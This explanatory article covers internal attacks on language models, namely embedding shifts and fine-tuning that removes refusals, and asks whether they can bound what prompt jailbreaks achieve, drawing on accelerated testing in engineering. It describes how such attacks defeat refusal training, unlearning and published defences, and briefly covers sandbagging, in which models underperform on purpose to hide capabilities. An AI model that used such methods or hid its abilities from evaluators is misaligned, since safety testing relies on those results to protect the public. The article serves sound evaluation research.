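# Attacks on a model's activations and weights as stress tests for worst-case misuse

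## How language models are attacked and why prompt tests set only a lower limit

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a developer releases one, evaluators usually test it for misuse by trying to get help with something it should refuse, such as making a biological weapon. Most of these tests work through the prompt, the text that a user types. Evaluators who have direct access to the model can also change the numbers inside it, which often brings out behaviour that none of their prompts could.

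Nobody who uses a chatbot through a website can change its activations or weights. Some researchers still propose such internal attacks as a stress test for these systems. They reason that if changing a model's internals yields a certain amount of harmful help, outsiders who can only write prompts will probably get no more than that. A reliable upper limit would be valuable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, and the benchmarks among them vary widely in quality and are hard to validate.

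### From text to reply, and where attacks act

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a company's network. The program cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a lookup table to replace each token with its embedding, a list of thousands of numbers. The embeddings go through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. Each layer takes in one list of numbers per token, mixes in information from the other tokens, and passes new lists to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the activations, also known as hidden states. They exist only while the model processes this text. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one as the next token of the reply, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

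A model's billions of weights determine what each layer does to the numbers. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every user and request.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by where they act. An input-space attack changes only the text. A person may write the text, a second language model may refine it over several rounds, or a search program may assemble a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply. An activation attack (latent-space attack) leaves the text and the weights alone and changes the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. A weight attack permanently changes the model, usually through fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. Che and colleagues group activation and weight attacks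 as model tampering attacks; "internal attacks" is a shorter name for them.

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. A prompt can contain the token "cat" or "dog" but nothing halfway between, whereas embeddings are continuous, so an attacker who can write to them can choose any numbers, including lists that match no word in any language. The search is also easier because embeddings, unlike tokens, can be changed by small amounts, and the attacker can use calculus to find which small changes will make a given reply more probable. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked embeddings with the weights frozen and no limit on the size of the change. When they fitted the attack to a single request, they needed nine rounds of adjustment on average to get the model to start complying. They estimate that this is about 10,000 times faster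 than comparable searches over tokens. Che and colleagues count embedding attacks as activation attacks, since no user can type one.

### What the attacks are meant to undo

A model learns from a vast amount of internet text, some of it dangerous. One of the two main ways developers keep the dangerous part from users is refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests being refused. The model learns when to refuse, but it mostly keeps the dangerous knowledge. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) described the result as a model that behaves well in most ordinary situations but still has latent harmful capabilities, which are liable to surface under unforeseen attacks.

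Unlearning is more ambitious. The developer trains the model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities, typically using one set of texts to forget and another to retain.

The success rate of an attack on refusal training is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as judged by a person or an automated grader. The crudest method looks for stock phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist" and counts every reply without one as a success. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this method counts nonsense as a harmful answer, and a harmful answer that contains an apology as a refusal. Che and colleagues used StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores replies for compliance. Even an accurate compliance score doesn't show whether the answer is correct, and Schwinn and colleagues concede that researchers generally don't check this.

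Researchers measure the success of an attack on unlearning by how much it raises the model's score on a test of the suppressed knowledge. A common test for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could serve both medicine and weapons. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so a model that has truly unlearned the subject should score about the same. A 30-point gain on such a test can't be converted into a rate of fulfilled requests, or vice versa.

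A harmless example from Schwinn and colleagues shows that the measured recovery of "unlearned" knowledge depends heavily on how many attempts are counted. Other researchers had trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the ordinary model answered 34.5 percent correctly and the unlearned model 3.6 percent. The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because a question counted as recovered if any of many attempts gave the right answer, while the ordinary model had one try. A real attacker can also try repeatedly, however. Sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question, with more randomness in its choice of words and no internal attack, already recovered 27.8 percent, which shows that much of the knowledge was still in the model.

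### Who can do what

A person with text access, through a chat window or a programming interface, controls little beyond the prompt. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also upload examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can use that copy but cannot see its weights. Google Cloud offers this service for some Gemini models, and according to its documentation, the process adjusts the model's weights. Such a customer can therefore attempt a weight attack, subject to any checks the provider runs on the uploaded data, but cannot edit activations directly. Anyone who holds the weights, whether the developer published them or a thief copied them, can write prompts, edit activations and retrain the model on a private machine.

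OpenAI is phasing out the middle kind of access, self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive ones in July, and will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other companies are expanding access. The start-up Thinking Machines, for example, released the full weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 and also sells fine-tuning of it as a service, according to Axios's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Downloadable models lag closed ones by an average of four months, according to a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series, and by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to an October 2026 analysis in the same series.

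When a model's weights are public, internal attacks are a direct threat because users can fine-tune away its refusals. An evaluator who tests only prompts has skipped the easiest route. Che and colleagues note that developers have skipped tests of internal attacks. They cite Meta's published accounts of its testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both released with open weights, which mention no such attacks.

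Users of a closed model with only text access can't edit its activations, so an evaluator's ability to do so does not itself put anyone at risk. For such a model, the same experiment matters only if the result is evidence about prompts that nobody has found yet. Casper called this use more indirect and also more interesting. It requires an extra inference from the effects of editing the model's internals to the effects of prompts, and that inference is most of the difficulty.

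### Why a prompt test cannot show that nothing remains

Evaluators need a stand-in because they cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 to the power of 20, or 10 to the power of 100, different prompts just 20 tokens long. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10 to the power of 80 particles. Real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but evaluators cannot exclude them for that reason, because some known successful attacks are gibberish too.

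An evaluator tries a tiny selection of the possible prompts and reports the worst result. That result can't be worse than the worst across all prompts, and trying more prompts can only raise the reported figure or leave it unchanged. Che and colleagues therefore describe prompt testing as giving a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. A harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but even a thousand refusals don't rule out a harmful reply to an untested prompt.

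How much a clean result is worth depends on how rare the failure is, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked this out. Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set, and two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harm at a rate *p*, or at half that rate. If none of the prompts yields harm, the odds on the worse hypothesis change by the factor

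((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^520

At a rate of one in 100, the factor is about 0.07, so a test with no failures is good evidence, cutting the odds to roughly a fourteenth. At one in 1,000, the factor is 0.77, and the evaluator learns very little. Even 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds once the rate drops below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that prompt benchmarks work well for common harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

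The calculation treats prompts as independent draws, which suits accidents in everyday use better than attacks. An attacker searches for a prompt that works and can then reuse or share it. A failure that random testing would find once in a million prompts may then become routine.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is a separate problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. It objects that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but does not act on it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural tests set a lower limit on a capability, and set an upper limit only if the model cooperates. The same paper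 predicts that adding random noise to the weights should make a concealing model revert to the replies it would give without concealment. If that holds, access to a model's internals would help with sandbagging as well as with undiscovered prompts.

### Borrowing from the bridge builders

Che and colleagues propose a remedy from safety engineering, where designers test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in service. They cite *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006), which traces the use of safety factors in engineering and toxicology. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) defines the usual safety factor as the largest load that does not cause a given type of failure, divided by the load applied. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can, in theory, bear twice the heaviest load it will carry. The term goes back at least to an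 1858 handbook by W. J. M. Rankine.

Engineers want this margin partly because loads and materials vary, and partly because their own theory may be wrong. Hansson says it covers, among other things, loads higher than anyone foresaw and failure mechanisms nobody knows about. Such a margin would appeal to evaluators of language models because their main worry is a prompt that no one has thought of.

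The analogy is weaker than it looks in two places, though. Hansson adds that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so that a structure may need one factor for permanent bending and another for metal fatigue. A generous margin against bending does not stop a beam from cracking after a million small loads. Load on a bridge also has a unit, and twice as many tonnes is plainly more of the same thing. Fine-tuning and prompting share no such unit. Whether rewriting the weights is a heavier dose of what a clever prompt does, or a different kind of strain altogether, is something that experiments have to settle. (Engineers who overstress parts to shorten a test face a further problem of conversion, from hours on the test bench to years in service.)

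The other weakness is that a failure is hard to interpret. A bridge that stands under double load will very likely stand under normal load, but one that collapses under double load may still be safe for normal traffic. Language models nearly always fail this kind of test. Che and colleagues found no method of suppression that withstood all their attacks. We can therefore learn little about a closed model from the fact that an internal attack succeeded, and any useful evidence must come from how far and how easily it did.

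That leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the internal result is an upper limit, meaning that real attackers do no better. The other is whether it forecasts the real figure, meaning that models with higher internal results also do worse in practice. Suppose an internal attack gets harmful answers to 95 percent of requests from each of three models, and real attackers then manage 2, 30 and 80 percent. The internal result is a valid upper limit for all three models but doesn't help tell them apart. Now suppose the internal results are 10, 20 and 30 percent and real attackers manage exactly double. Anyone who knows the ratio can forecast the real figures perfectly, but anyone who treats the internal results as upper limits will badly underestimate how often real attackers succeed.

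Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time against safe and unsafe models alike gives no evidence about which kind the evaluator has. The strongest internal attacks risk being uninformative in this way. Che and colleagues report that the internal attacks that outscored prompts were largely different from those that tracked the prompts' success. Fine-tuning on biology papers mostly gave higher scores than prompts did, while milder changes, such as deleting some of the weights or training on ordinary encyclopedia text, tracked the success of prompts more closely.

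## What reliability engineering requires of an accelerated test

Manufacturers can't determine how long a part will last from its safety factor, so they run accelerated tests. They expose samples to more heat, voltage, vibration or wear than customers will, and use the early failures to estimate how long the part would last under use conditions, the conditions of ordinary service. Often they have no other option. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose builders may have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years.

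### Tests that forecast life and tests that find faults

Engineers use the name "accelerated test" for two procedures with different purposes. A quantitative accelerated test predicts how long a product will last in use. The engineers know beforehand which failure modes (distinct ways of failing, such as a corroded wire or a cracked joint) concern them. They also have a formula, from physics or from long experience with similar products, that relates stress to how fast the failure develops. They run samples at several raised stress levels, fit the formula to the failure times, and calculate the product's life under use conditions.

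A qualitative accelerated test only finds weaknesses. The best-known kind is the highly accelerated life test (HALT), which doesn't measure life despite its name. Engineers subject a product to harsh combinations of stresses, such as vibration with temperature swings, and see what breaks. They then look for the root cause, judge whether the same failure could happen to a customer, and change the design or manufacturing process if it could.

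High stress sometimes causes an extraneous failure mode, one that would never occur in use. Escobar and Meeker report that Wayne Nelson's 1990 textbook on accelerated testing describes a costly effort to remove such a failure mode. Customers gained nothing from the repair because they would never have encountered the failure.

Suppose three of ten amplifiers break during a two-day HALT that shakes and heats them. Engineers can't turn that into a yearly failure rate, because they have no formula for the combined effect of the stresses and some of the failures may be ones that wouldn't happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker add that forecasting from the same data is very risky because engineers use the results to change the product, so the amplifiers that go on sale differ from the ones tested. Meeker and two colleagues later included trying to predict product life from a HALT in a list of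 common pitfalls.

### The acceleration factor

The simplest way to speed up a quantitative test is to use the product more often. In an example from Escobar and Meeker, a washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If it survives the same number of loads on a test bench that runs 112 a week, its median life falls to about 10 months. The bench runs 14 times as many loads a week, so the acceleration factor is 14.

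For stresses in general, the relation is

T(x) = T(use) / AF(x)

Here T(use) is the time to failure under use conditions, T(x) is the time to failure under the test stress x, and AF(x) is the acceleration factor at that stress. The factor is 1 under use conditions. Statisticians call this relationship the scale-accelerated failure-time model.

The factor can vary with the stress level, but at any given level it is the same for every unit. A weak unit that would last one year in service and a strong one that would last 20 both fail 14 times sooner on the bench. The ratios between lifetimes therefore stay the same, and Escobar and Meeker compare changing the temperature under this model to changing the units of time.

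This is a strong assumption. If the extra stress also widens the spread, the factor for the first 1 percent of units to fail differs from the factor for the median. An engineer who applies the median factor to early failures will then mispredict the failures that matter most to a manufacturer. A product with two failure modes usually violates the assumption too, because the stress speeds up one mode more than the other.

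Even the washing-machine arithmetic can be wrong, in either direction. A toaster that runs without pause doesn't cool down between slices, and the built-up heat may change how many cycles it survives. But working a machine harder doesn't always strain it more. Some components of copying machines last for more cycles when the machine prints faster.

### Heat and the Arrhenius formula

Heat is one of the commonest ways to speed up a failure, because many failures begin as slow chemical reactions and reactions run faster when they are warm. The chemist Svante Arrhenius found the usual formula for this effect in the late 19th century. It depends on the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome before they react. The higher the barrier, the more steeply the reaction speeds up with temperature. With the activation energy *E* in electronvolts (eV) and both temperatures in kelvins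 (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), the acceleration factor is

AF = exp[*E* × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets, and 11,605 converts electronvolts to kelvins.

Suppose engineers test an electronic part at 125°C that will be used at 55°C, and its known failure mode has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15, the reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvins, is about 0.000536. Multiplying by 11,605 and then by 0.7 gives 4.35, and *e* to the power 4.35 is about 78, so the failure develops about 78 times faster in the test. If half the samples fail within 1,000 hours, or six weeks, the forecast median life in use is about 78,000 hours, or nearly nine years.

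The acceleration factor depends exponentially on the activation energy, so a modest error in the energy can change the factor a lot. Escobar and Meeker give the example of an adhesive joint meant for use at 50°C and tested at 120°C, for which earlier experience put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV and 46.4 at 0.6 eV. Engineers also use a rule of thumb that a reaction's speed roughly doubles with every ten-degree increase, which would give a factor of 128 over the same 70 degrees, whatever the failure mode.

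Real products usually fail through a more complicated process than one simple reaction. Degradation may take several steps, each with its own energy barrier. If one slow step controls the pace of the whole process, as engineers hope, the formula still works well over a limited range of temperatures. Escobar and Meeker consider this impossible to verify completely in most applications, and prefer to call the fitted number a "quasi-activation energy".

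### A failure that the test hides

Suppose the same part also has a second failure mode, unknown to the engineers, with an activation energy of just 0.3 eV and a median life of 5,000 hours in the test. Raising the temperature from 55°C to 125°C speeds up this failure only about 6.5 times.

| Failure mode | Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Median life at 125°C | Median life at 55°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
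| Known | 0.7 eV | 78 | 1,000 hours | 78,000 hours |
| Unknown | 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 5,000 hours | 32,000 hours |

In the test, the known failure mode destroys nearly every sample long before the unknown one can occur. In service, the unknown mode occurs first, after about 32,000 hours (less than four years), so the forecast of 78,000 hours overstates the part's life by a factor of about 2.4. The unknown mode is a masked failure mode because it matters in use but rarely appears in the test, where another failure happens first.

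The chance of missing the unknown mode depends on how much the samples vary. Suppose the two modes act independently and each has lognormally distributed lifetimes, as engineers often assume, with about two-thirds falling between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. Only about one sample in 90 would fail by the unknown mode at 125°C. A test of 20 samples would have roughly an 80 percent chance of showing no such failure, yet at 55°C the unknown mode would occur first in about 89 percent of parts. Testing more samples at 125°C would help a little, but testing at a lower temperature would help more, because the two modes have equal median lifetimes at about 77°C.

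The dangerous hidden modes are those that respond least to the test stress, because they make the forecast too optimistic. A hidden mode with a higher activation energy than the visible one would fall even further behind at low temperature, so the forecast would still hold.

*Prediction of Elastomer Lifetime* (Gillen, Bernstein and Celina, 2017) explains that when two reactions contribute to the ageing of rubber, the one with the lower activation energy becomes more important as the temperature drops, and eventually dominates. The Arrhenius formula gives a straight line on a graph of log lifetime against the reciprocal of temperature. The shift between reactions bends that line, so the true life at room temperature is shorter than the extrapolation predicts. *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction* (Celina, Gillen and Assink) reviewed earlier evidence of such bends in polymers. Several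 studies had demonstrated changes in activation energy, though often without fully quantified data.

A straight line through the test data is therefore weak evidence that the line can be extrapolated. Gillen and colleagues report that a rubber sealing ring's stretchiness, density, stiffness and sealing force all began to change sharply at about the same time at each test temperature. These times fell neatly on a line with an activation energy of 116 kilojoules per mole, or 1.2 eV. Extended to 25°C, the line gives a life of about 55,000 years. The researchers place very little confidence in that figure because 25°C is so far outside the temperatures they tested.

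Companies have relied on forecasts like that and sold or installed products that failed early. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) describes two cases. In 1972, AT&T introduced a radically new lead-acid battery with a predicted life of 70 years, based on an accelerated test. It installed hundreds of thousands of them, but problems began in 1978 and a large proportion needed replacing. In the 1980s, General Electric stopped accelerated testing of a refrigerator compressor after one year without a failure, and it had more than a million in service by 1987. The first one failed after a year and a half, virtually all would eventually have failed early, and the replacements cost more than $450 million. Meeker doesn't trace either case to masking, so they are evidence about overconfident testing in general, not about masking in particular.

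Statisticians can analyse both modes when both show up in the test. Whitman, an engineer at the statistics-software maker JMP, analysed 48 gallium nitride transistors that a customer had tested at 320, 337 and 355°C. The transistors failed in two ways, with activation energies of about 2.4 and nearly 6 eV, and the high-energy mode became more common as the temperature rose. To study one mode, Whitman treated each transistor that had failed by the other as if it had been removed from the test at that moment, so that its failure time in the mode under study was known only to be later. This works if the two modes are independent. At the intended 150°C, the low-energy mode dominated overwhelmingly, with a median life of a little over 10^11 hours.

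That is more than 11 million years, and it depends on an acceleration factor of over 100 million. The separation of the two modes is sound, but it can't account for a third mode that nobody saw. A test that stopped after 2,100 hours could easily miss a mode with an activation energy of 0.7 eV and a median life of 10,000 hours at 320°C. Such a mode would reduce the median life at 150°C to about 280 years.

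### Failures and protections that exist only in the test

Extraneous failures waste money in a qualitative test, as in Nelson's example. In a quantitative test they also distort the forecast. According to Meeker, new failure modes at high stress lead to incorrectly optimistic conclusions if nobody recognises them, even though one might expect additional failures to make a product look worse.

The reason is that shorter lives at the hottest point make the line steeper, which raises the forecast at lower temperatures. In the earlier example, a part with a 0.7 eV failure has a median life of 1,000 hours at 125°C and should have one of about 300 hours at 150°C. If a plastic seal softens at 150°C and halves that to 150 hours, an engineer who doesn't notice the seal and estimates the activation energy from the two medians will get 1.1 eV. The formula then gives a median life of about 108 years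 at 55°C instead of nine.

Escobar and Meeker found a break of this kind in data on insulation for high-performance electromagnets. Other researchers had tested the insulation at five electrical stresses, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to estimate its life at 50. On logarithmic axes, the results at the four lower stresses lay close to a straight line, but those at the highest stress did not. Insulation engineers attributed this to a build-up of heat that was unimportant at lower stresses, and Escobar and Meeker left the highest-stress results out of their reanalysis.

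A test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) had the same problem but a different result. Engineers tested 50 LEDs at each of six combinations of temperature and current, from 61°C and 30 milliamperes up to 130°C and 40 milliamperes. They wanted to estimate how long the LEDs would last at 20°C and 20 milliamperes, and counted an LED as failed once its light had dropped to 60 percent of the starting level. No LED dimmed that much during the test, so they extended each LED's curve to estimate when it would. A new failure mode appeared at the hottest combination. According to Escobar and Meeker, the engineers' first attempts to include the data from that combination gave physically impossible estimates of life in use, and the later analysis left those data out.

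In a related analysis of LED data, statisticians added a term to the model to improve its fit at high temperature and current. Extrapolated to use conditions, the new model predicted that the LEDs would fail sooner in normal use than under the harsher test conditions. That prediction was absurd enough to reveal the error, but an error that only doubled the predicted life would have been much harder to notice.

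Extra stress can also protect a product from the damage it will suffer in use. Rubber in air hardens as oxygen reacts with it. At high temperature, the reaction near the surface uses up oxygen before much can reach the interior, so the interior hardens less. In slow ageing at room temperature, oxygen usually reaches all of the rubber. Gillen and colleagues measured this in sheets of nitrile rubber 2 millimetres thick. At 125°C the surface hardened much more than the middle, and at 80°C the hardening was nearly uniform. An engineer who judged the hot sample by its average condition would underestimate the damage. A better measure is often how far the rubber stretches before it breaks, because cracks start at the hardened surface regardless of the interior's condition.

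Some faults appear only between the extremes. Porter, who managed engineering development at the testing firm Entela, described valves that had a fault at one particular temperature but performed well at any higher or lower one. A test at one or two fixed temperatures would have missed the fault, and adding more heat would not have substituted for testing at the right temperature.

### What makes a forecast credible

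Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must generate the same failure mode that occurs in the field, not just the same number of failures. They advise engineers to raise the variables that cause failures in service, and to focus on one fairly simple mechanism at a time. The best justification for extrapolating is detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how the stress drives that mechanism, though long experience with similar products can sometimes substitute for it. R. A. Evans argued in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 1977 that engineers are not entitled to rely on an accelerated test just because they need an answer quickly and have no other method.

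Engineers can check part of this from the test data. If heat only speeds up one process, multiplying all the times in the decline curve at one temperature by a constant should make it match the curve at another. Gillen and colleagues applied this check to nitrile rubber aged at five temperatures between 64.5 and 125°C. The curves coincided almost perfectly, with multipliers that rose from 3.7 at 80°C to 130 at 125°C. For two cable insulations from a single manufacturer, the curves for one matched, but those for the other changed shape with temperature, a clear sign of changing chemistry. The curves for a third insulation changed shape above the temperature at which most of its crystals melt.

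This check is much better than comparing one lifetime per temperature because it uses every measurement, but it still covers only the temperatures in the test. The nitrile data imply that the rubber would last about 70 times longer at 25°C than at 64.5°C, or nearly 100 years, but only if the activation energy stays the same over the 40 degrees in between. To investigate that temperature range, Gillen and colleagues recommend measuring how fast the material consumes oxygen. The technique is sensitive enough to work close to room temperature, long before the rubber shows visible damage.

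Engineers disagree about how much acceleration is too much. In 1991 Evans called factors of 10 reasonable and dismissed much larger ones as "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, the factor of 78 in the worked example is suspect. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, report that Sweden's nuclear power plants allow factors of up to 250 when testing cables, seals and other polymer parts, and assume an activation energy of 0.8 eV when the real one is unknown. Simulating 40 years in a reactor building takes about 58 days in an oven at a factor of 250, and four years at a factor of 10.

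The Swedish limit came from studies of cable insulation, and plant staff have asked whether it suits every polymer. Jacobson and Celina consulted scientists, testing institutes, suppliers and users in Europe and the Americas and found no broad agreement on a method or guideline. The published data do not easily support a rigid limit and suggest that the factor should depend partly on what would happen if the part failed.

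A low factor does help in the example with the masked failure. The engineers would have to test at about 89°C instead of 125°C to bring the known mode's factor down to 10. With the same spread of lifetimes as before, the unknown mode would then cause about 27 percent of the failures, and a test of 20 samples would almost certainly reveal it. The test would take much longer, though, because the median time to failure by the known mode would rise from six weeks to nearly 11 months. The factor is also only a rough guide to the danger that one failure mode will mask another. A part whose known failure had an activation energy of 0.3 eV could be tested at 125°C with a factor of 6.5, well within Evans's limit. But that is still 70 degrees above its normal operating temperature, and some other chemistry might become the main cause of failure within that range.

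Escobar and Meeker recommend extrapolating as little as possible, but they doubt that data alone can show when an extrapolation has gone wrong. The samples tested closest to use conditions fail least, so they provide the least information. In a test of an electronic device meant to run at 10°C, 14 of 15 units failed at 80°C, 10 of 100 at 40°C, and none of 30 at 10°C. The result at 10°C is little help in choosing between two models that both predict few failures at that temperature.

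Engineers can vary the uncertain assumptions and see how far the forecast moves, which is called sensitivity analysis. High-voltage tests of one generator insulation suggested that its life falls with the ninth power of the electrical stress. Raising the stress from 120 to 170 volts per millimetre would then divide its life by about 23. The factor would be about 11 with a seventh power and 46 with an eleventh.

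The forecast can change even more when the form of the formula is uncertain. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs in which the estimated time for the first 10 percent to fail was 900 million cycles if life depended on the logarithm of the compression distance, and 84 million if it depended on the distance itself. The data and the engineers' experience with the same failure mode in similar materials both favoured the logarithm. But the data did not rule out the alternative, and a cautious designer could still plan for the lower figure.

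## The argument that a stronger attack bounds a weaker one

An attacker who can alter a model's activations or weights and also write any prompt can do everything that a person with only a chat window can do. The stronger attacker's best result therefore can't be worse than the weaker one's. Evaluators can start from this logical guarantee, whereas an engineer who tests a part at high temperature has no such guarantee about its life at room temperature.

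### The combined attacker

Let *p* be a way of turning harmful requests into prompts, *c* a change to the model's activations or weights, and S(*p*, *c*) the resulting attack success. One of the permitted changes is to change nothing. Then

max over *p* and *c* of S(*p*, *c*) ≥ max over *p* of S(*p*, no change)

The right-hand side is the success of the best possible prompts against the model as released. The left-hand side is the maximum over a larger set of attacks that includes every prompt against the released model, so it can't be lower. Suppose the best prompts get 60 percent of requests fulfilled, and every possible change to the weights makes the model more cautious. The attacker can then leave the weights alone and still get 60 percent.

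The argument doesn't depend on why models refuse, so it would hold even if prompts and fine-tuning exploited unrelated weaknesses. It also holds when time is limited, since an attacker with 100 hours can use them all on prompts. But both attackers must be tested on the same requests and scored by the same grader, and the one who combines prompts with internal attacks must have every option that real users have. Che and colleagues, for example, ran their internal attacks on single exchanges, whereas real users can hold long conversations.

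### Internal attacks with fixed prompts

Evaluators don't usually run the combined attack. They change the model and then give it a fixed set of requests, often in plain words. Take an invented model with these success rates:

| | Model unaltered | Best internal change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 2% | 45% |
| Best prompts | 60% | 90% |

The combined attack's 90 percent is a valid upper limit on what prompts can achieve. But an evaluator who alters the model and uses only plain requests sees 45 percent, less than the 60 percent that prompts alone reach. The inequality allows this because attacks on the model alone don't include attacks that change the prompt. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually outscored prompts, with a few exceptions. Because they ran their prompt attacks and internal attacks separately, this is an empirical finding about their models and doesn't follow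 from the inequality.

Embedding attacks have a geometric version of the same problem. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines two sets of attacks. The first contains every string of a given length that an attacker could append to a request, and the second contains every small shift in the embeddings of the request's own tokens. The second set is infinite, but it doesn't contain the first, because no small shift in the existing tokens is equivalent to adding new ones.

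A limit can be exact when attacks can make only small changes to the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that vulnerability is at most one minus robustness, provided that attacks stay within a set distance of the original input and do harm only by changing the output. If 90 percent of inputs keep the same output under every change within that distance, an attacker confined to it can succeed on at most 10 percent. The paper states that the proof doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, because they are too far from the original text.

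Experiments with adversarial training show how much can lie outside the region. In adversarial training, developers attack a model and train it to behave well under the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues trained small open models against bounded shifts in embeddings, which made most of them much harder to break with prompts. But the models tended to refuse harmful requests phrased as commands and comply with the same requests phrased politely. *MixAT* (2025) reports the same weakness in two versions of the open model Zephyr-7B, both trained against embedding shifts. They fulfilled at most 2.5 percent of plain harmful requests, but for about 70 percent of the requests, at least one of a varied set of prompt attacks succeeded. An evaluator who had used the embedding attack from training, centred on the plain requests, would probably have reported a low figure too.

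The remedy in *MixAT* is to centre the shifts on rewordings of the request as well as on the request itself. For a request *x*, the new set of attacks is

{ *x′* + *δ* : *x′* is a rewording of *x*, and *δ* is no larger than *ε* }

where *δ* is the shift in embeddings and *ε* its maximum size. Since *δ* may be zero, the set contains every rewording on the list, along with its near neighbours. Training Zephyr-7B against this set cut the figure of 70 percent to 15. For an evaluator, the lesson is to run internal attacks on top of many different prompts. Just reporting the higher of a prompt result and a separate internal result achieves less, because that figure is only certain to cover the prompts already tried.

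The set can still miss rewordings that nobody has listed. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, blame such omissions for the success of very simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They use a second language model to generate prompts likely to produce a given harmful answer. They also prove a limit on the remaining error. If the loss (the measure of how badly the model does under attack) never exceeds *M* in size, and the probabilities of generated and real prompts differ by at most *ε* on average, then the average loss on the two kinds of prompt differs by at most 2*Mε*. With *M* = 1 and *ε* = 0.05, that is 0.1. However, nobody can measure *ε* for the whole of human language, and a guarantee about the average prompt gives little protection from an attacker who needs only one successful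 prompt.

### The search gap

Hu and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, poor coverage of prompts and failure to find the worst shift around a given prompt. The second undermines the limit even if the evaluator runs the full combined attack. The inequality compares the best attacks that exist, but evaluators know only the best ones they have found, and the difference is called the search gap.

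Let *B* be the best possible result of the combined attack, *P* the best possible result of prompts alone, and *F* the result that the evaluator actually gets. The search gap is *B* − *F*, and the margin between the two kinds of attack is *B* − *P*. The evaluator's figure is a valid limit on all prompts only if

*B* − *F* ≤ *B* − *P*

which means that the search gap must be no larger than the margin. In the invented model, *B* is 90 percent and *P* is 60, so the margin is 30 points. An evaluator who finds an attack that succeeds 70 percent of the time has a gap of 20 points and a valid limit. One whose best attack succeeds 50 percent of the time has a gap of 40 and reports a figure 10 points below what prompts can do.

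Nobody knows *B* or *P* for a real model, so evaluators can't check this condition directly. They can instead hold back some strong prompt attacks and test whether the internal attack's result exceeds theirs. Real attackers also have a search gap, which gives evaluators some extra margin, but there are many attackers, they have longer to search, and they share what they find.

A stronger search can find far more successful attacks than a weaker one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adapting the search to each defence and using far more computing raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. Against two of the defences, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded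 as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

The study used only prompt attacks, so it measures the search gap of prompt tests, but it is also relevant to internal tests. If an evaluator had tested one of those two defences with an internal attack and it had succeeded 40 percent of the time, that would have looked like a very generous upper limit for prompt attacks compared with a prompt result of 1 percent. But better prompts succeeded more than twice as often as that internal attack would have.

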